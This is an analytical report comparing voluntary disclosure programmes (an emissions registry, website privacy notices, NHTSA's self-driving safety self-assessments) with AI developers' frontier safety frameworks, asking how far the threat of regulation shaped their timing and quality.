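In 1992 Congress created a voluntary registry in which companies could record how much they had reduced their greenhouse gas emissions. A company could later use this record as evidence of its reductions, and utilities hoped it would earn them credit under any future law limiting emissions. The registry resembles AI safety disclosure more closely than the other pollution programmes do, because it produced voluntary reports.

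The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) describe the original 1994 rules as "intentionally flexible to encourage the broadest possible participation". Companies could choose which gases to report and, according to Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE's voluntary climate registry program*, whether to report for the whole company or for individual projects. Their baseline could be any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical figure for what they would otherwise have emitted.

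Suppose a utility's emissions rose from 50 million tons in 1990 to 55 million in 1998 because it sold more electricity. It also upgraded one power plant in those years, which saved 1 million tons a year. It could report the upgrade as a project and claim a reduction of 1 million tons. Or it could estimate that it would have emitted 58 million tons without its efficiency measures, and claim a reduction of 3 million. Both claims could be accurate and within the rules, although the utility's total emissions had risen by 5 million tons.

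The registry looked like a success when judged by total claimed reductions. ES Magazine's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Emission Reductions Continue to Rise* reported that companies and other organisations claimed reductions of 212 million tons for 1998, almost three times the 74 million claimed for 1994. The 1998 total came from 1,507 projects and equalled about 3.2% of the country's emissions.

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared utilities' claims with their actual emissions, calculated from the detailed fuel data that utilities also had to give another federal agency. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell. In an earlier version of the study, which Grist described, emissions had actually increased in 323 of 550 reports (59%). Lyon told Norris, in *Power Plants Dirtier Than Claimed*, that a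 company "will tell you the good stuff and not the bad stuff" unless someone forces it to tell the whole truth.

Kim and Lyon found that joining the registry had no significant effect on utilities' carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. A growing utility can emit more in total without emitting more per unit. The study therefore shows mainly that participants reported selectively and that the registry did little to change how they generated power.

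Participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure, as one would expect if the threat of a law encourages companies to volunteer. But the reports this pressure produced were less informative than they looked. Pressure from environmental groups, by contrast, made companies less likely to join. Kim and Lyon think this is because the groups saw the registry as greenwash, a way for polluters to look cleaner than they were.

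Companies in states with more Sierra Club members were more likely to join 33/50, but Delmas and Montes-Sancho found no such relationship for the Climate Challenge. Sierra Club membership is therefore an unreliable measure of the threat of regulation. Its link to joining may also reflect whether environmental groups think a particular programme is worth having.

In 2002 President George W. Bush called for a more rigorous registry that could support credits under a future cap-and-trade scheme, and the Department of Energy issued new rules in 2006. In 2025 the department proposed withdrawing the rules on reporting, certification and independent verification. *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025), written for a free-market advocacy group, supports the proposal. Companies have less reason to pay for verification when they no longer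 expect a law that would reward them for it.

An AI developer has as much freedom as those utilities had. It can choose which earlier model to compare a new one with, or describe an improved safeguard without saying whether the model's overall risk went up. Outsiders have nothing like the utilities' fuel data to check its claims against.

### Privacy notices under a threat of legislation

Website privacy notices are a closer comparison with AI safety frameworks, because researchers scored what companies had written. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress on a survey of about 1,400 websites. In its main sample of commercial sites, 92% collected personal information, but only 14% included any information about what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. The following month the commission's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, warned that legislation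 would be necessary unless the industry was regulating itself effectively by the end of the year.

The commission judged sites by four fair information practices. A site should tell people what it collects (notice), let them decide how it uses the information (choice), let them see and correct what it holds about them (access), and protect the information (security). A Georgetown University survey in 1999 and the commission's survey in 2000 both sampled busy commercial sites.

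| Year | Sites with at least one privacy disclosure | Sites covering all four practices |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 66% | About 10% |
| 2000 | 88% | 20% |

The 1998 figures are not directly comparable, because that year's main sample was not limited to busy sites.

Posting a disclosure was much easier than covering all four practices. Between 1999 and 2000, the share of sites with a disclosure rose by 22 percentage points, while the share covering all four practices rose by only about 10. Counting only disclosures would have made the problem look nearly solved by 2000. The commission's standard was also lenient, since a site got credit for addressing each practice even in part.

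But the content did improve. The share of sites covering all four practices doubled in a year. Among sites that had posted something, it rose from roughly 15% to 23%. The most popular sites did better, with 42% covering all four in 2000. This looks more like companies doing the easy part first, and some going further, than like pure symbolism.

The surveys cannot show how much of this was due to the threat. Online shopping was growing quickly and customers worried about giving their details to strangers, so companies may have had other reasons to post notices. They could also copy one another's notices at almost no cost. The surveyors didn't check whether companies kept the promises on their sites.

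In May 2000 the commission voted three to two to ask Congress for a privacy law because it considered the industry's progress too slow. Congress had passed a law to protect children's information in 1998 but did not pass a general one, and in 2001 the commission's new chairman dropped the request. Companies thus avoided a general law even though the commission had judged their disclosures inadequate.

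### Programmes that changed more

Companies have sometimes cut pollution under voluntary goals. EPA's *Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making*, a collection of research summaries, includes a study by Bui and Helgeson of factories that make printed circuit boards. Factories cut their toxic releases significantly in states that had set reduction goals, even though those states had no penalties for missing them. Bui and Helgeson interpret the goals as a credible threat of stricter regulation. The law also required these factories to publish their releases, so they could not claim reductions they had not made.

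The greenhouse gas registry may also have had an effect outside the electricity industry. In the same collection, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih used confidential census data to compare manufacturers that took part with similar ones that did not. Participants' electricity costs fell by 4–8%, and the difference lasted at least three years, although their fuel costs did not change significantly. Saving electricity saves a factory money, so it has a reason to continue even if the threat of a law disappears.

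Stricter entry rules might keep out symbolic participants, but they also tend to keep out most companies. Coglianese and Nash call this the participation paradox. The EPA's demanding Performance Track programme had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Even so, the agency's inspector general found that many members had not met their commitments and that some had more violations than their industry's average. The EPA also tried to continue 33/50 with tougher entry conditions, but failed.

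Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when companies face the threat of a mandate and the government can verify their claims, but that even then the effects are usually small. Most of the studies they reviewed compare participants with companies that stayed out. This is a reasonable way to test whether joining matters, but it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a threat that both groups face, such as the proposed wastewater rule for metal finishers.

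In 2007 Ohio invited 100 of its largest polluters to join Tox-Minus, a programme in which they would set their own five-year goals for cutting toxic releases. Forty-four of them joined, along with nine other facilities. All 53 reported on their progress for the first year, but only 42 did for the second.

Griffiths and colleagues found that the invited facilities significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. Participants did better than the others only on pollutants that the Clean Air Act already covered. A company that received an invitation knew the state had noticed how much it polluted, and some companies may have feared mandatory cuts if the voluntary ones failed. The largest polluters also had the most to cut, so part of the decline may have had another cause. But if the invitation did work as a threat, it also reduced emissions at companies that never joined,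 and a study that used those companies as its comparison group would have missed most of the effect.

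## Self-driving cars: voluntary safety reports without a rule behind them

The closest precedent for a frontier safety framework is probably the VSSA, NHTSA's voluntary safety report for self-driving cars. In both documents, a company explains how it keeps a new and hard-to-test technology safe. When NHTSA first proposed such reports in 2016, it said it might later require them. A year later it made them explicitly voluntary, and bills to require them later failed in Congress. If companies disclose mainly because they expect a mandate, they should have lost interest in publishing these reports after the bills failed.

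### From a signed letter to an open format

In its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016, NHTSA planned to ask each developer for a Safety Assessment Letter covering 15 areas, such as cybersecurity, crash protection and the conditions in which the car could drive itself. For each area, the company would tick a box to say that it met NHTSA's guidance, did not meet it, or considered it not applicable. A company official would sign and date every answer. NHTSA wanted the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new automated feature on public roads, and another after any significant update. It added that the process might be "made mandatory through a future rulemaking".

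The letters would have scored badly on specificity, because a reader learns very little from a ticked box. But they would have contained claims definite enough to be proved wrong. If an official had signed that a car met the guidance on handling system failures, and investigators later found that it did not, NHTSA would have known whom to question.

The threat of a mandate soon weakened. By March 2017, under a new administration, the White House budget office had cleared NHTSA to collect the letters, but the agency stressed in written testimony that they were voluntary and that it was exercising "regulatory humility" (NHTSA, 2017). That September it replaced the whole policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which it described as "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism".

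The new guidance turned the letter into the VSSA, which a company publishes in any format, without signatures or a deadline. NHTSA cut the 15 areas to 12 safety elements by dropping privacy, ethics and vehicle registration. Five of the 12 concern driving: system safety, the roads and weather the car can handle, how it detects and responds to objects, what it does when something fails, and how the company tests all this. The other seven are the interface with people, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education and compliance with the law.

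NHTSA published a one-page example, the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, to help companies write their reports. It covers only crashworthiness, for an imaginary car, and suggests items such as a "summary of benchmarks for testing". A company could describe its crash tests without giving any results and still follow the template closely.

### The bills of 2017 and 2018

Congress was considering a mandate while NHTSA was backing away from one. A bill that passed the House in September 2017 would have required the Department of Transportation to mandate safety assessments within two years of enactment and to accept the voluntary reports until then. A Senate bill would have given companies 90 days from enactment to submit a safety evaluation. Yet Laing (2018) found in *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* that only General Motors, Ford and Waymo had published a report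 by September 2018, when the Senate was still considering its bill.

Companies had little reason to prepare early. NHTSA estimates that a VSSA takes about 600 hours to produce, so four employees could write one in about a month. A company could have waited for the Senate bill to pass and still met the 90-day deadline. Companies would have had more reason to prepare early if the bills had required evidence that takes years to collect, such as crash rates over millions of miles.

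Companies also had little reason to prevent the bills from passing. Both would have let each carmaker sell tens of thousands of self-driving cars a year, and up to 100,000 under the House version. A short safety report was a small burden for a company that wanted to sell such cars.

The Senate never voted on its bill, and both bills expired in January 2019. The Trump administration had argued that it lacked the power to require the reports. Heidi King, NHTSA's deputy administrator, said in 2018 that "a need to regulate hasn't been demonstrated". Companies therefore had no reason to expect a mandate from the agency.

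Some carmakers were open about their lack of urgency. Honda told Laing that it had "no plan to submit a self-assessment in the near future", and Hyundai said it would not release anything at that point. Toyota was still exploring the idea, Fiat Chrysler was noncommittal, and Volkswagen promised a report when it was ready to test in the United States. Of these five companies, only Volkswagen appears under its own name on NHTSA's 2026 index of reports.

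### Participation after the threat faded

The counts below come from Laing, NHTSA, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules. The comparison figures only roughly indicate how many companies could have published a report, because some developers do not test in California and some permit holders are far from selling a car.

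| Date | Companies with a report | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 1 | 49 companies with California test permits |
| September 2018 | 3 | 55 companies with California test permits |
| Late 2019 | 16 | 62 California test permits |
| June 2020 | 23 | 66 companies with California test permits |
| October 2024 | 27 | 59 developers that NHTSA identified |
| August 2026 | 26 | No comparable figure |

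Most of the growth came between September 2018 and June 2020, when the bills were failing or dead and NHTSA was refusing to require reports, so the threat of a federal mandate doesn't explain the growth well. The technology was also spreading, and more companies had something to report.

State governments gave companies another reason to publish. From July 2018, according to the NTSB, a company wanting to test in Pennsylvania had to submit either its Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) or a separate plan for reducing safety risks, and two companies chose the VSSA. Other states told NHTSA they would consult the reports when deciding on permits. Where a report helped a company get a permit, it was not purely voluntary, even though no federal law required it.

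Growth then slowed. NHTSA dates only 12 of the reports on its index to 2022 through 2024. The agency must by law estimate how many companies will respond to its request, and it originally assumed 60 a year. NHTSA's *Supporting Statement* (2021) lowered the estimate to 20 a year, assuming that 60 companies would each publish a report every three years. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed for the next renewal in 2025, cut the estimate to four.

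Cost does not explain the low numbers. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) puts the labour for one report at about $70,600, which is trivial for a company developing a self-driving car. But the reward may have been small too. The index received 33,832 page views in its first three years, or about 31 a day, so a company could not expect many customers to notice its report. NHTSA says that some of the 32 developers without a report may be at too early a stage or may work through partners.

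NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index listed 26 companies in August 2026. It also named nine, including Uber, Lyft and Argo AI, whose links NHTSA had removed because they no longer worked. Tesla and BMW were on neither list, although the Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* describes BMW's report in some detail.

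NHTSA does not seem to have followed the reports closely. In 2025 it wrote that it knew of no company that had updated its full report, but Automotive Fleet's *Ford Updates Safety Self-Assessment for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021) had covered Ford's new version. NHTSA also dated only two reports to 2018 and 2019 combined, although the NTSB had counted 16 by late 2019. Some of NHTSA's later dates may belong to updated versions that replaced the originals. A company that knows its regulator is not tracking changes has less reason to keep its report up to date.

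### What the reports contained

The first three reports were 33 to 44 pages long and described similar technology. Traffic Technology Today noted that Waymo, Ford and General Motors were all testing cars that could drive themselves only within a mapped area of a city. The passages on testing that Laing quoted from each report show how much an outsider could check.

| Company | What it wrote about testing | What an outsider could check | What the passage leaves open |
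|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Two people ride in each test car until the cars can operate safely without a driver | The number of people in the car | How safe is safe enough |
| Ford | Two-person teams ride in all test cars after "rigorous training and certification" | The number of people in the car | What the training covers and how many trainees fail |
| Waymo | It "conducts extensive testing" on public roads, on a closed course and in simulation | Whether its cars are on public roads | How much testing, and with what results |

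General Motors' condition for removing its safety drivers has the same weakness as an AI developer's promise to pause "as appropriate", because in both cases the company decides when the condition is met. The statements by General Motors and Ford about two-person teams are better because a photograph of a test car with one person inside would disprove them.

Consumer Watchdog complained in *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that Waymo's report "reads more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment". The report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), does open with the company's mission and its hope of saving thousands of lives. But Consumer Watchdog also credited Waymo for publishing something when its competitors had not.

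Some later reports were more technical. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2021) names engineering methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and cites Singapore's technical reference for autonomous vehicles. Naming a method is more specific than calling the work "rigorous", because an engineer can look up what the method involves. An outsider would still need to see the analysis to know whether Motional had done it well.

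BMW addressed all 12 of NHTSA's elements, with small changes to the headings, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. A company can easily cover every element when it decides how much to write under each heading.

The NTSB found that the reports differed widely in topics and level of detail. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* quotes an NTSB investigator, Becic, who called some of them "quite detailed and technical" and others "marketing brochures". The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* concludes that the reports have "a very limited benefit" and that many lack meaningful safety information. EE Times Europe's *AV Safety-Report Scorecard Reveals Gaps in Information* (2021) was similarly critical and blamed NHTSA for not requiring companies to report any specific data.

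The programme therefore produced some good reports without a credible threat of a federal mandate, but also many poor ones. These assessments do not show whether quality fell as the threat faded.

### The death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator who was supposed to be watching the road had been streaming a television show. Uber had not published a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), and Arizona had not required the company to apply for permission to test.

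The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, the division had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving, and its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

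A voluntary report might not have revealed any of this. If Uber had published one in late 2017, it could have truthfully said that its operators trained for at least three weeks, that it banned them from using phones, and that every car had a camera pointing at the operator. Readers would have found this reassuring, but managers rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that they had ever checked this operator's. To learn that, someone with the power to insist on an answer would have had to ask Uber how often it checked the videos.

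Uber published its first VSSA on November 2, 2018, seven weeks before it resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh. Before testing resumed, it also created a safety department and put a second person back in each car. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that the company promised to release more information in an August 2020 update, after the NTSB had partly blamed its policies for the crash. Public criticism explains this timing better than the threat of a mandate does, although Pennsylvania's permit rules may also have contributed to the first report.

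After its investigation, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety report from every company testing a self-driving system on public roads. It also recommended that NHTSA evaluate the reports and decide whether each company had adequate safeguards, including ways to make sure operators pay attention. States could then use NHTSA's judgement when deciding which companies to let test on their roads. At the NTSB's hearing in November 2019, board member Jennifer Homendy said that NHTSA had "put technology advancement here before saving lives", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019).

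Evaluating a safety statement matters even when the statement is mandatory. NTSB (2021) describes a company that imported a driverless shuttle without a steering wheel. To get permission, the company had to tell NHTSA how it would operate the shuttle, and it said a trained attendant would always be in a position to take control. The shuttle was in a minor crash on its first day in service in Las Vegas, and the attendant did not have easy access to the manual controller.

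NHTSA rejected the recommendations in March 2020. NHTSA (2020) told the board that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the reports, and that a voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. The NTSB classified this response as unacceptable. In 2025 NHTSA renewed the programme unchanged over objections from Homendy, by then the board's chair. NHTSA replied that it was only extending its permission to collect the existing reports, not reconsidering what they should contain.

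### The case for leaving the format open

NHTSA had previously imposed requirements too early. In the 1970s it required heavy trucks to stop in much shorter distances than existing models could manage. Manufacturers had to fit more powerful brakes and antilock computers, which proved unreliable, and some trucks lost the use of their brakes entirely. A federal court struck the requirements down. In a December 2020 notice asking for comments on how to regulate automated driving, NHTSA (2020) used this case to warn that a premature standard could measure the wrong thing or give people a false sense of security.

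The same could happen with a fixed reporting format. California requires companies to report how often their test cars hand control back to a human or have it taken over by one. A company could lower its count by testing on quieter roads, without making its cars safer. If a federal format had used this number as the main measure of safety in 2017, it might have rewarded the companies that tested in the easiest conditions.

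But the brake rule set performance requirements for trucks, whereas a duty to publish a safety report would not have forced any company to redesign its cars. The NTSB also accepted that some elements, such as how well a car perceives its surroundings, could not yet be measured well, and argued that NHTSA should therefore assess each company's safeguards as a whole. NHTSA's argument is a good reason to leave the choice of measures open, but a weaker reason to keep publication optional.

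NHTSA's notice discussed safety cases, which would keep this flexibility. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The company chooses its own measures, thresholds and tests. If it published the results, outsiders could see whether it had met its own standards. NHTSA considered encouraging safety cases through guidance, and now uses the VSSAs as a starting point for meetings where it learns about companies' safety cases. The regulator may therefore know considerably more than the public.

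The notice also raised the possibility of mandatory disclosure, which NHTSA had already imposed in one case. When it exempted the delivery company Nuro from some vehicle standards in 2020, it required Nuro to report crashes and other information about its driverless vehicles. The agency thought regulation of automated driving would probably be necessary "at some point", but expected to keep relying mainly on guidance for the foreseeable future. Few reports followed this vague threat. NHTSA dates four of the reports on its index to 2021 and two to 2022.

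### The crash reporting order of 2021

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that help with steering and speed while a human remains responsible. In the first year, companies reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, of which 108 caused no injuries and one caused serious injuries, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Reports ADS, ADAS 12-Month Crash Data*.

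Streetsblog's *Fed. AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) reported that vehicles with advanced automation were crashing far more often than previously known. Tesla reported the most crashes involving driver assistance, with 273, followed by Honda with 90. The order thus produced safety data from two companies that are not on NHTSA's index of voluntary reports. They had not withheld these figures from the VSSA programme, which does not cover driver assistance.

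The data had serious gaps. *Self-Driving Safety Check* points out that the figures did not include how many miles the vehicles drove. Suppose one company has 30 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million miles. The first has 3 crashes per million miles and the second has 10, but the crash counts alone make the first look three times as dangerous.

Companies also had to report only the crashes they knew about. Tesla collects data directly from its cars, which may partly explain its high total. A carmaker that relied on customer complaints could miss many crashes and so look safer. An AI law that required developers to report only the incidents they discover would similarly penalise those that monitor their models most closely.

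Differences in reporting also make it hard to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' research body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that until a 2025 amendment, companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers had to clean the data before they could make a fair comparison.

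Five years after the order, there was still no standard way to compare companies' safety claims, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Waymo publishes its mileage and reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, based on more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Outsiders can use this mileage and the mandatory crash reports to calculate Waymo's crash rate. No national rule requires companies to publish mileage, and most of Waymo's competitors publish little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates in the same way.

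When NHTSA was preparing to renew the VSSA programme, the IIHS suggested asking each company to explain in its report how and where it would publish data on crashes and on how much its cars drive. Companies would still have been free to decline, but outsiders would have had a better chance of checking the claims of those that took part. NHTSA thanked the IIHS for its analysis but left the reports' contents unchanged.

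### Federal requirements in 2026

The threat of regulation has since returned in a different form. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The Department of Transportation also urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

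At the same time, the administration was loosening other rules. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to let highly automated cars omit the brake pedal, as part of an effort to speed up development. These steps concern vehicle behavior and equipment, and none would require a developer to publish a VSSA or a safety case. NHTSA's current approval to collect the voluntary reports runs until April 2028.

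## What AI companies published as laws approached

Self-driving car companies published most of their safety reports while Congress was losing interest in requiring them. AI companies had their busiest period for publishing frontier safety frameworks under similar conditions. Of the 12 companies that have ever published a framework, seven published their first between February 3 and 17, 2025. California's governor had vetoed the best-known AI safety bill four months earlier, and President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January.

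The companies faced a voluntary deadline. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Four more companies joined later, by METR's count.

### Publication dates and deadlines

Zhu collected the published versions of all 12 companies' frameworks. The table sets their dates beside the main pledges, bills and laws.

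| Event | Frameworks published or revised around it | Best explanation for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023: White House pledges | Anthropic (September 19), OpenAI (December 18) | Unclear, since the pledges set no deadline |
| May 21, 2024: Seoul commitments | Google DeepMind (May 17), Naver (June 17), Magic (July 2) | The summit, at least for the first two |
| September 29, 2024: veto of California's SB 1047 | Anthropic's revision (October 15) | Unclear |
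| February 10, 2025: Seoul deadline | First frameworks from Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA; revision by Google DeepMind | The voluntary deadline |
| August 2, 2025: EU duties begin for general-purpose AI models | xAI's final version (August 20), Google DeepMind's revision (September 22) | Possibly EU law |
| January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect | Anthropic's compliance framework (December 19), xAI's revision (December 30) | California law |

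OpenAI's revision of April 15, 2025 does not fit any of these dates.

### The White House pledges

In 2023 companies promised the White House that they would test their models, share information about dangers and report publicly on what the models could do. They said they intended to keep these pledges until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Nobody asked them for a framework with danger thresholds, but Anthropic published the first one that September. The idea more likely came from METR, which had introduced it earlier that year, than from the White House. OpenAI followed in December, seven weeks after President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government, though not to the public.

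The July pledges covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then available. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept the pledges.

Wang and colleagues gave the companies an average score of 53% on their pledges. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Four of the six founded the forum in the same month as the first pledges, and the forum later published guidance partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But its members are also among the largest developers and have the most staff to write reports.

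Even OpenAI, the highest scorer, failed two of the seven indicators on public reporting, the only pledge about publishing. Wang and colleagues found no adequate report on its model's limitations or appropriate uses.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 was a much more definite threat. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The legislature passed it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

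A company that hoped to deter the bill by disclosing more had about seven months to do so. Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic published their first frameworks in that time, but DeepMind's and Naver's appeared within a month of the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not publish their first frameworks until the following February. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly opposed the bill.

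Lobbying was probably an easier way to stop the bill than disclosure. A company would have needed very good disclosures to convince a majority of legislators that the law was unnecessary, while the bill's opponents had to convince only one governor. Companies could also point to what they had promised in Seoul before they had to deliver it.

After the veto, a company that had disclosed only to deter the bill could have disclosed less. Anthropic revised its framework 16 days later. The original committed Anthropic to pausing if its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures, while in the new version Anthropic said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu counts 47 commitments that the revision weakened or removed, 10 that it strengthened and 22 that it added. But the veto is unlikely to be the cause, because a revision of this size must have taken longer than 16 days to write.

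### The Seoul deadline

Seven companies published frameworks in the same two weeks of February 2025 because of the Paris summit, where a company that had signed in Seoul and arrived without a framework risked public embarrassment. The European Union had already adopted its AI Act, but that does not explain the timing, since companies knew the Act's duties for general-purpose models would not begin until August.

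The deadline doesn't explain why companies made the promise. They signed it on the day EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. Some companies may have signed hoping to soften or avoid further laws. If so, the threat of laws helped produce the promise, even though the summit determined when companies kept it.

To meet the deadline, a company had to do little more than publish a document. xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened and took another six months to finish it. Meta published its framework a week early, then replaced the file by the end of March without changing the version number. Zhu compared the two files and found that the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available. Stelling and colleagues gave 12 companies a median score of 18%, and seven of those companies had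 published their first framework in the fortnight of the summit.

Companies also published system cards late or not at all in the months after the summit. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its model card. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI did not publish Grok 4's model card until August, around the time it finished its framework. No law yet required these documents, but Google and OpenAI had pledged to the White House to report on significant new models.

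The problem extends beyond the leading developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the cards of models that anyone can download. The safety terms in a card depended more on which company had made the model than on how popular the model was. Many cards warned in general terms that the model might produce harmful content but did not describe how the developer had tested it or where its safeguards had failed. If a common threat of regulation had shaped these cards, they should have become more alike, although many of the developers may have felt too small to worry about regulation.

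### The European and Californian deadlines

xAI published its final framework 18 days after the EU's duties began, and Google DeepMind revised its own a month later. By then neither company could have been trying to deter the law. The dates alone are weak evidence that they were complying with it, because xAI also had an overdue draft to finish.

The topics that the frameworks cover are better evidence. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Few frameworks had covered manipulation before. Google DeepMind added it in September 2025, two months after the EU published the Code. Of the frameworks that METR surveyed that December, only DeepMind's and NVIDIA's listed it. Anthropic added risk tiers for manipulation in March 2026, in a separate document that it keeps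 for legal compliance.

Anthropic and DeepMind both chose manipulation, a neglected topic, after the Code named it. A general wish to look responsible does not explain why they chose the same topic. DeepMind's choice is weaker evidence that the Code influenced it, because its researchers had studied manipulation before the Code existed.

The legal explanation is much stronger for December 2025. Anthropic published its compliance framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and xAI published a revision two days before. xAI also retitled its document from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which closely follows the statute's wording. The changes to xAI's text were modest. Zhu counts five new commitments, three stronger ones and one weaker one.

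### Three years of transparency scores

Publication dates are weak evidence of quality. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard by a Stanford-led team, was the first attempt to track how much AI developers disclose from year to year. Its 100 questions cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself (such as whether the company discloses its size), and how people use it.

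| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' own searches |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies prepared |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, researchers' searches for six |

The first rise fits the idea that a growing threat of mandates improves disclosure. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act and Wiener introduced SB 1047. But the researchers had also changed their method. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, companies used these reports to disclose new information on about 17 of the 100 questions.

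AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer gained the most from this, with new information earning roughly half of their points. They are small developers that SB 1047 would probably not have covered, so a direct request from researchers who were going to publish the scores explains their disclosures better than the threat of a law does.

The average then fell by 17 points, during a period when the EU's duties took effect and California adopted SB 53. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a reversal of earlier progress. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, because the team replaced some questions and set stricter standards for others, according to the project's web page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The researchers also had to find the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic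 and Mistral, which had prepared reports in 2024.

Some companies' scores fell far more than others', so a harder test cannot explain the whole decline. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5 and Google's by 6, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the energy used and carbon emitted in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

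Only 15 of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition are categorized under risks and safeguards, so a company could write a much better safety framework and hardly change its score. The index is therefore a better test of whether pressure for safety disclosure made companies more open in general, and the pressure seems not to have done so. Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than those that had not, but mostly on matters such as usage policies.

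The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 edition all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to earn a very good one. IBM's score of 95 shows that much more disclosure is possible. The three highest scorers, including IBM, all focus on business customers, who may ask more questions before they buy.

### Safety grades in July 2026

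The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, grades AI companies on safety. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Overall scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3 (an A+).

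The table also gives grades for two of the six areas. "Safety frameworks" covers what companies have committed to in writing, and "risk assessment" covers the testing they have done.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
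| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

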